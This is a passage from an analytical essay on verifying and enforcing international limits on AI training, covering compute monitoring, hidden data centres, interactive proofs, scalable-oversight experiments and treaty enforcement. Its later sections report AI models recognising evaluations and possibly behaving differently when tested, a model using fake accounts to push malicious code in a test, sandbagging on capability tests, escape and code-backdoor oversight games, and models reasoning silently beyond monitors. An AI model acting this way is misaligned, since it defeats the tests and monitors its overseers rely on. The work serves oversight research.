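Shavit also estimated that inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. He assumed there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By Epoch AI's figures, that is somewhat more computing power than the world had at the end of 2025. By the same formula, catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors. That would be a large agency, but none of its inspectors would need to be able to design the model they were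 looking for.

Simple instruments can help too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether an ordinary power meter could expose training that a data centre had disguised as answering users' questions. In training, many processors work in step, which gives their power use a regular rhythm that a standard algorithm for finding signals in noise can detect. After a day, the best disguise in the tests escaped detection in about one run in seven. It also needed 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model, which would stretch a one-month run to nearly two months.

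These methods work only on chips that the enforcer knows about. An unregistered chip has no meter and cannot be selected in a random draw from the register.

### How the limit gets harder to police

The length of a forbidden run affects how long the enforcer has to find it. For the hidden laboratory's run to 10²⁴ FLOP, the exact chip speed in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, gives the same month as before at 40 per cent utilisation:

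10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A training run takes ten times as long with a tenth of the chips. One hundred H100s would need a little under ten months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and they fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A violator can therefore break a limit set at that level at a site far too small for satellites to pick out.

A higher limit on training compute is easier to police. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. To exceed that in ten months, a violator would need 100,000 H100s. These would draw about 130 megawatts on Scher and Thiergart's figures and be hard to conceal. But a limit of 10²⁷ permits a thousand times more training compute than a limit of 10²⁴. States that want an agreement they can verify may therefore argue for a higher limit than states that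 want a strict one.

The advantage of a high limit fades as algorithms improve. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, puts the gain in efficiency at about threefold a year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, then after t years it needs 100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ. That reaches 10,000 when

t = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

In about two years, then, a model whose training would be conspicuous today could be trained at a site at the breaking point. Two years after that, training it would take only 1,000 chips. These dates depend on how fast the chip requirement falls, which is uncertain. If it only halves each year, reaching the breaking point takes 3.3 years, but if it falls fivefold each year, it takes 1.4.

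Better hardware would shorten this further. Scher and Thiergart report that AI chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. If a violator could always buy the newest chips, better hardware and algorithms together would cut the power it needs almost fivefold a year, from 100 megawatts to 10 in about 18 months. Strict tracking of new chips would slow this by leaving the violator with old ones, but it can't stop better algorithms from spreading.

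*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an initial limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with a meeting at least once a year to revise it as algorithms improve. Lowering the limit keeps dangerous models illegal, but smaller and smaller sites can then break the law. If the limit fell far enough, enforcers would have to monitor people's own computers, which Shavit rejects as highly unacceptable on ethical grounds.

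### Testing the hidden laboratory

The hidden laboratory is well below the breaking point, so satellites would probably not pick it out. Visiting every possible site isn't practical either. If 280 inspectors each visited one site a week, they could make about 14,000 visits a year, enough to cover every known data centre above 10 megawatts at least ten times. But up to 30,000 data centres may be big enough to house the laboratory, and its owners have no reason to call it a data centre.

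Secret AI projects have to buy chips and hire people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists ways to detect this activity, including anonymous channels for whistleblowers, financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, interviews with researchers, and search warrants. It also proposes sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project and owners willing to sell it chips. Scher and colleagues add that staff might report a project because they are afraid of superintelligence.

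A company or criminal group can't stop the local police from using these methods, so the enforcer has a reasonable chance of finding the laboratory if the host country cooperates. Success is far from certain, because 1,000 chips is a small purchase. Epoch AI cites reporters who found vendors in China taking orders for 200 or 300 restricted chips at a time, and one order for 2,000. Selling those chips is legal in China, but under a limits agreement that included China, the government would have promised to close that market.

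### Testing the defecting state

Chip smuggling is also the closest thing to a real test of a defecting state. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be enough for 13 programmes of 50,000 H100-equivalents each. It assumes that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the chips that left legal channels. The plausible range for that share is 10 to 80 per cent, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

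The United States tried to enforce this rule without the right to inspect buildings in China, and it had some success in tracing sellers outside the country. Catching one smuggler can also expose earlier shipments, which helps a prosecution but may come too late to stop the state's 58-day run to 10²⁶ FLOP. The enforcer's best opportunity is in the months when the state is buying chips and preparing buildings.

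A state could put all 50,000 chips at one site or divide them among ten sites below the breaking point. Dividing them makes each site harder to see but gives the enforcer ten chances. If it had a 25 per cent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

If each of ten sites had a 5 per cent chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be only 40 per cent. The real chance would be lower if one security service protected all ten sites in the same way, as it probably would, because they would then tend to stay hidden together.

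The state could go further and divide the chips among clusters too small to register. MIRI simulated this and concluded that its draft had a loophole, because it counted a cluster's speed but not its memory. MIRI now proposes to count both, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites. A training run on the scale of the leading models would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that all the technicians would keep the secret. That is plausible for a company, but a state that can imprison whistleblowers and their families may be better at preventing leaks.

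AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, considers a much larger violation. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. *Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as the defecting state's project. It advances slowly because the world has about 200 million by then, and about half of those are doing AI research in the open.

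The estimate is a judgement on which the team disagreed, but it suggests that the danger from hidden chips depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. A hidden stock of 500,000 chips may not matter much against 200 million, but it could be the most powerful cluster in the world under an agreement that shut down most large data centres. Schelling's argument about ten hidden bombs also applies, because a strict limit makes each undetected chip more valuable.

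### When AI does the hiding and the searching

Both sides would use AI, and it is not obvious which would gain more. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the same contest for secret nuclear programmes. They give the ability to evade detection a score P(t) and the ability to detect a score D(t), and subtract one from the other:

Relative advantage = P(t) − D(t).

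A negative result favours the inspectors. Allison and Herzog start evasion (P) at 20 and detection (D) at 50, because most experts think detection is currently ahead. They then let evasion improve smoothly, as commercial AI does, while detection improves in occasional jumps. Nuclear inspectors, for example, gained wider powers only after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

This pattern favours the violator. For example, if P doubled every year and D stayed at 50, evasion would overtake detection in about 16 months, and doubling D would delay that by only a year. The scores are arbitrary, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the problem rather than as a forecast. Their most useful point is that inspectors may leave promising detection software unused for years because of slow testing, bureaucracy, and worries about sovereignty and commercial secrecy. Giving the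 agency a more intelligent AI would not help much if approving it took three years.

AI could help a violator plan better and make false records more convincing, but it can't eliminate the heat that the computers produce. The best disguise in the power-meter tests failed within a day six times out of seven. A more capable AI might find a better disguise, but there is no good measurement of how much better it would be.

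AI might help the violator more by reducing the number of people who know the secret. Suppose that each member of staff has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project. With 50 staff, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent. If AI lets the violator manage with ten, that chance falls to 18 per cent. The violator doesn't need to be more capable than the enforcer to gain this advantage.

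The enforcer's AI would be most useful where evidence exists but nobody has time to examine it. It could compare customs forms, company accounts, electricity records and satellite images for millions of buildings. But even a good system would produce many false leads. If it searched a million buildings for one hidden laboratory and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buildings with no laboratory.

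A better AI could shorten the list of suspect buildings only if the data show some difference between the laboratory and the others. If the laboratory's power use, cooling and paperwork all match those of a cold store, more intelligence won't help, and somebody has to inspect the building in person. When the data do contain a difference, the enforcer has an advantage, because the violator must keep all its false records consistent with those held by suppliers, banks and electricity companies, while the enforcer needs to find only one contradiction. A company controls few of those outside records, but a state may control most of the ones within its borders, which leaves the enforcer fewer independent sources to compare.

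Relative intelligence therefore matters most in ambiguous cases, where the records contain a real but faint inconsistency. A violator with a much better AI could probably hide such inconsistencies from a weaker enforcer. This supports premise 2, but for a smaller part of the task than the argument needs.

### What the enforcer is short of

The enforcer is intelligent enough for most of this task. Against the defecting state, it mainly lacks access. It may have good reason to suspect a site and still be unable to enter. Even an AI far more capable than the state's would have this problem, unless it broke into the state's computers or the enforcer used force. Scher and Thiergart make the related point that physical inspections can often replace verification technology that isn't ready yet.

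An enforcer looking for a hidden laboratory can usually get a warrant but doesn't know where to use it. The most valuable data it lacks are about chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the enforcer can track all new chips, it has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Governments could start registering chips before they agree on any limit. Each year of delay adds more chips to trace and gives a state that plans to cheat more time to divert them.

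Better access and better data would do little to help find a system once it has been trained because, as Shavit notes, a violator could copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards.

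## Checking a system more capable than the checker

Power meters and customs records can indicate how much computing a model took to train, but not what the model can or would do. Some limits would depend on those abilities and behaviors. OpenAI's proposal, for instance, concerns how capable an AI becomes relative to people. Other limits might forbid models that can design a pathogen or that would resist an order to shut down.

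Suppose a state gives inspectors full access to a model and tells them that the model complies. The inspectors then have to judge the model rather than search for a hidden building, and the model may be more capable than both the inspectors and any AI they own.

### Finding an answer and checking one

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by writing out a multiplication:

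193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Cole reportedly said it took him three years of Sundays to find the two factors. Anyone in his audience could have confirmed them in a few minutes with a pencil, without sharing his talent or trusting him. The same is true of many puzzles, such as a hard sudoku or a school timetable with no clashes.

This works when somebody claims that a thing exists and can produce it. A claim that no such thing exists is harder to confirm, because there is nothing to produce. This is a problem for an enforcer that has to confirm a model stays within a limit. An inspector can show that the model breaks the limit by finding one prompt that makes it design a pathogen, but even after a million prompts produce nothing harmful, the inspector can't be sure that the next one won't.

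### Questioning an unlimited prover

Interactive proofs can settle some claims of absence too. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however capable, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

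A small example shows how this is possible. Take three switches, x, y and z, each either off (0) or on (1). A lamp lights if x and y are both on, or if z is on. The formula

g = xy + z − xyz

equals 1 when the lamp lights and 0 when it doesn't. The lamp lights in five of the eight settings, but suppose the prover claims that it lights in six. The verifier could simply try all eight, but the method below also works when there are far too many settings to try.

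The prover first has to show how the total depends on x. Adding up the formula over the four settings of y and z gives the line 2 + x, which is 2 when x is 0 and 3 when x is 1, for a total of 5. A prover that claims 6 must send a different line, such as 2 + 2x, which gives 2 and 4. The verifier checks that these add up to 6, then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for x, even though a real switch can only be set to 0 or 1.

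Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random number. The prover then has to defend that wrong value in a second round about y, and another wrong value in a third round about z. To keep the numbers small, both sides use only the remainder after dividing by the prime number 101.

| Round | True line | Line the prover sends | Random number | True value | Value the prover must defend |
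|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x | 2 + 2x | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 + 20y | 1 + 40y | 2 | 41 | 81 |
| 3 | 40 − 39z | 40 + z | 5 | 47 | 45 |

At the end, the verifier puts 20, 2 and 5 into the original formula and gets 47, but the prover's last line gives 45, which exposes the lie. In each round, a false line matches the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers, so the prover's chance of escaping over three rounds is at most 3 in 101, or about 3 per cent.

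With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If it uses a prime near 10⁴⁰ and the formula is as simple as this one, its chance of missing a lie is about 1 in 10³⁸. To prove that a puzzle has no solution, the prover shows in the same way that the number of solutions is zero.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this technique, and Adi Shamir used it to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. The theorem says that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast verifier of the answer to exactly those problems that a computer could solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is finding who would win a board game with perfect play, as long as the game can't go on too long. A poor player could therefore question an unbeatable one and learn,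 almost for certain, who has a forced win.

Premise 2 is false for claims of this kind, because a more capable prover has no better chance of deceiving the verifier. But the verifier needs random numbers that the prover can't predict, and it has to know exactly which formula the claim is about.

### A proof that nobody had understood

The best recent example of a weak checker comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at a line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

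The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. One of the independent checking programs had accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That program only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and could never have found the proof. According to KIberblick's German news report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody had yet understood the proof.

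People spent most of their effort making sure that the programs had checked the right statement, because a flawless proof can still prove something other than what its author says. Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version more than a year earlier, and experts had examined the version in Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched the Mathlib version. Sutherland also found that the proof relied on only three standard axioms, which ruled out a hidden extra assumption.

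The communities also took precautions against faulty or hostile software. They used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, two of which came with proofs that they could not accept a false proof. They ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no working code, so that nothing malicious in the original files could interfere. Nobody suspected Alpöge of an attack, but an enforcer would need the same precautions with a proof from an AI it didn't trust.

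### Claims that cannot be written precisely

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, the claim "This model is not dangerous" has no one-sentence statement in which every term is exactly defined. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of one half.

Narrowing the claim helps less than one might expect. To verify the claim "No prompt makes this model give instructions for a nerve agent", a proof checker needs a definition of "instructions" as a property of a string of characters. A narrow definition would miss instructions written as a story or a computer program, and a broad one would cover chemistry textbooks. Whether the instructions would work also depends on the chemistry and the reader's skill. Claims about what a model is willing to do are even harder to formalize, because they concern situations nobody has listed.

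Claims about computation are much easier to state exactly. A model's owner might claim, for example, that a given training record produced a given set of weights, or that the model answered 412 questions correctly from a fixed list of 500. The owner could in principle prove such a claim to inspectors who lacked the computing power to repeat the work, though producing the proof would add to the owner's costs. Inspectors would then know the model's score for certain, but not whether the 500 questions were a good measure of danger.

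This gives limits on training compute an advantage over limits on behaviour, because "this run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations" is a statement about arithmetic. Inspectors must still establish by physical means that the owner has no other chips.

### Proofs of safety

If a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found, an AI might be able to prove its own safety to people less capable than itself. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made this case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which proposed running powerful AI only on hardware and software proved to meet stated requirements. AI would do the difficult work of writing the programs and proofs, and a small checker that people understood would check the proofs, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote them.

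*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) divided the problem into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification within the world model, or at least that the probability of a breach is below some limit.

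Requiring owners to prove that their systems are safe appeals to an enforcer because the owners have to do the hard part. If states made it illegal to run a powerful system without a valid proof, inspectors would never have to discover a danger for themselves. The rule would have a serious drawback, because it would also ban safe systems whose safety nobody could prove. At present, it would ban every large language model, since nobody can prove that any of them is safe.

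The most serious objection is that the world model may be inaccurate. An AI that talks to people affects the world through psychology, markets and politics, and nobody has reliable equations for those. A proof holds only as far as the model is accurate, and a very capable AI might act in ways the people who wrote the model had not imagined.

Even with ordinary software, a proof of correctness can miss flaws in the hardware. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that proofs about software had not covered and that could let programs read data they were not allowed to see.

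Large language models are also hard to prove things about, because they consist of billions of numbers with no written design explaining what each does. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI could extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Nobody has yet done this for a leading model.

Proofs have become much easier to write. The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. After the Riemann proof, human labour no longer looks like the main obstacle to proofs on a far larger scale. But making proofs easier to write doesn't provide a world model or a definition of harm.

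Mechanically checked proofs may be useful sooner for the enforcer's own equipment. A weak enforcer could ask a strong AI to prove that the program inside a power meter reports every reading it takes, then check the proof mechanically. That property can be stated precisely, so the proof would make the equipment harder to attack without anyone having to define what a safe AI is.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

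When a claim has no precise form, the overseer has to rely on judgement. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported an encouraging early experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone.

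Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the result changes as the gap in capability grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, the Houdini. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating at a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

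p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of games. These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's:

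| Game | What the Houdini does | Estimated success of oversight | Who gains from more general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | 13.5% | Both sides, the Guard more |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers and the Guard picks one | 51.7% | The Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a working program | 10.0% | Both sides, the Houdini much more |
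| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% | The Guard |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The figures for the other games are far lower, but a Guard that acted at random in those games would almost never win, so they can't be compared directly with Debate's.

The results depend on how much each side gains from general ability and on which side the game favours to begin with. In Wargames, greater general ability improved the Guards' results but not the Houdinis'. The Guards' estimated chance of success is still only 9.4 per cent, so the game must strongly favour the escaping AI from the start.

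The Backdoor Code estimate deserves less weight than the others. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards. The 10 per cent figure comes from extrapolating fitted lines. Stronger Houdinis won more often mostly because their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the flaw better.

General ability doesn't always help. Engels and colleagues suggest that skill at a task stays flat until a player is clever enough to attempt it, then rises, then levels off once there is nothing more to learn. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by leaving the total at 1, 6, 11 and then 16, so a superintelligence that went second would lose every time to an opponent who knew this.

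Premise 2 fails for tasks with such a ceiling if the enforcer can reach it. An agreement's designers should therefore prefer checks that a modestly capable enforcer can carry out perfectly. None of the four oversight games had an obvious ceiling at the levels tested.

A weak overseer might also use a trusted AI to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if each step works 90 per cent of the time, all three steps in a three-step chain succeed only 73 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues find that extra steps generally don't help when the game favours the Houdini at equal ability. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

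Small failure rates also add up over the life of an agreement. If an enforcer must pass a test of this kind every month, each test carries a 1 per cent risk of failure, and any failure is permanent, the chance of having kept control falls to half after 69 months, or a little under six years.

### Debate since 2025

Experiments in 2026 showed more precisely when a weaker judge can use a stronger AI's help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model propose answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second model of the same strength agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one pairing, the strong model solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles on its own, and the judge solved 12.5 per cent.

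The critic helped in three of the five pairings, including that one. In those three, the judge scored about 14 to 16 points higher than when it heard only the proposer, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as evidence in itself.

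The pattern is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but it makes sense. A critic can point to one test case on which a program fails, and the judge can run that case. The enforcer needs a critic that is good at finding faults and a judge that only has to confirm them. This supports part of premise 2, because some system on the enforcer's side still needs considerable skill. That system might be a copy of the model under inspection. However, Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

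Debate may help human judges more than AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they were right 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer did not improve their accuracy. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

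These gains are real, but an inspectorate that was wrong a third of the time would be little use against a catastrophic risk. Debate also had inconsistent results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of similar models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.

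The best way to present the arguments depends on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. It reports an average gain of 6.3 per cent over debate for the weakest judges, but losses of 2.8 and 3.7 per cent for stronger ones. An enforcer would have to choose its procedure again whenever it upgraded its own AI.

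*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes a stricter approach. A person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, however persuasive the model is. Each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were 20 per cent and the checks were independent, all five checks in a series of five would pass a false claim at most about 3 times in 10,000. The difficulty is again in dividing a claim such as "this model is safe" into parts that somebody can check.

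### Models that recognise a test

Without a proof of safety, inspectors would probably rely heavily on tests. They would put a model in situations where it could do harm and record what it did. Such tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way during them as it would outside them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not be sure of it, and can behave normally even if it suspects a test, but inspectors can no longer assume that it hasn't considered the possibility.

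Inspectors could learn almost nothing from testing models that suspect they are being tested. Suppose that one in ten models is dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that a test exposes nine in ten dangerous models when they don't suspect a test. A model that passes then has only a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. In the worst case, a dangerous model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it did so 96 per cent of the time, the test would expose only 3.6 per cent of dangerous models, and a model that passed would still have a 9.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 per cent before the test.

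Repeating the test a hundred times would expose the dangerous model about 97 per cent of the time if the model's suspicions varied at random from run to run. But the runs wouldn't be independent, because whatever makes a scenario look artificial the first time will probably still be there the hundredth.

The effect of evaluation awareness on a model's behaviour is uncertain. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. This awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic offered little estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

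XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised they were being tested. If a company and a government institute that cooperate closely can't settle the question, rival states probably won't either.

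*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. In the paper's simulated recreation of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

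Inspectors could read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models AISI tested was about six minutes. A model that can do that much without writing could also silently consider whether it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

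Limits on capability have a related weakness, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability or may be holding back. Its score is therefore evidence of the least it can do, while verifying a limit requires evidence of the most it can do. Until someone finds a reliable way to measure that maximum, states that want to limit capability will also have to limit training compute, even though compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

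## Stopping and deterring a violator

Even if the enforcer finds a forbidden project and can prove it, the owner may carry on, and someone would then have to stop the project. Premise 2 holds for this task if stopping a project takes at least as much capability as protecting it.

A forbidden model is usually easier to stop during training than afterward. The owner has to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks, which takes steady power, reliable cooling, loyal staff and clean software, and the enforcer needs only one of these to fail. During training, the enforcer faces a state and whatever AI the agreement permits. Once training ends, it also faces the forbidden AI, so the strength it needs depends mostly on when it acts.

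### The timing condition

The enforcer acts in time if

d + r < B,

where d and r are again the times the enforcer takes to notice and then to act, and B is the breakout time.

The table applies this to the defecting state. The numbers are invented, except for the 58-day training run calculated earlier. The first two rows also include 120 days for installing the chips, which is about as fast as anyone has built a leading data centre, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

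| What the state does | Breakout time | Detection | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs hidden chips, then trains | 178 days | 90 days | 60 days | Stopped with 28 days to spare |
| Does the same a year later, when algorithms are three times as efficient | 139 days | 90 days | 60 days | 11 days too late |
| Expels inspectors from a permitted data centre and trains there | 58 days | 1 day | 60 days | 3 days too late |
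| Does the same, but other states have agreed their response in advance | 58 days | 1 day | 14 days | Stopped with 43 days to spare |

The enforcer in the last row is no more capable than the one above it, but it succeeds because governments have already decided what they will do. In the other rows, diplomacy and arguments among allies would take up most of the 60 days, and a more intelligent AI might do little to shorten them.

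Detection also involves luck. If the enforcer has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the hidden programme in each 30-day period and needs 60 days to respond, it must make the discovery within 118 days. The chance of that is

1 − 0.8^(118/30) ≈ 0.58.

Cutting the response to 14 days raises the chance to 70 per cent, with no improvement in detection.

The condition may become harder to meet as an agreement ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development but keep adding chips. In the main example, computing power doubles every six months and the weaker country starts six months behind. If it broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the stronger country's paused AI. Two years into the pause, its larger stock of chips would let it catch up in 5.7 months.

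Gan calculates that the agreement stops being worthwhile once this time falls below about 6.9 months, because deterring a breakout then takes more monitoring than the countries' gains from cooperation justify. In the example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These periods depend on assumed values, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would be a problem for the five-year pause in *Plan A*. Freezing the number of chips would stop the time from falling in this way, though algorithms could still improve.

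Removing chips would lengthen the warning time much more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips under monitoring so that people could still use existing AI. Their agreement therefore depends on governments being willing to act quickly.

### How MIRI's draft would stop a violation

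MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 gives enforcement to states rather than to an AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower cap of 10²³ for further training of existing models. According to MIRI's summary, a technical body would monitor the larger permitted runs and could pause any it found alarming. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions.

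A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council orders an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member state may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows ten days for a similar explanation, and Scher and colleagues suspect that even five days may be too long for AI.

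If the violation continues, the Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Except in emergencies, member states would try diplomacy, trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before anything violent. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

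This coalition wouldn't need a superior AI against most countries, because it would include the two leading AI powers and their armed forces. It is much weaker if one of those two is the violator. The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Either could still attack the other's project, because the draft lets any member act on credible evidence and has the Council review the action only afterwards. A country could therefore veto an inspection and still be attacked, even though the inspection might have shown that the attack was unnecessary.

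A state could also leave openly. Under the draft, it must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. Finke recommends four months' notice for a similar agreement, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is long enough for two 58-day training runs, so a notice period protects the other members only if inspectors stay until it ends.

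### When a threat is enough

An enforcer that deters violators seldom has to stop one. In the simplest account, deterrence works if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the agreement.

Suppose a government is considering an illegal training run to help its software industry and expects to gain $3 billion. If it is caught, its trading partners will impose restrictions that cost it $20 billion. With a 30 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $6 billion, so the violation isn't worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show how a weak enforcer, such as a small office that reads customs records, can deter a strong state as long as that state's trading partners act on the office's findings.

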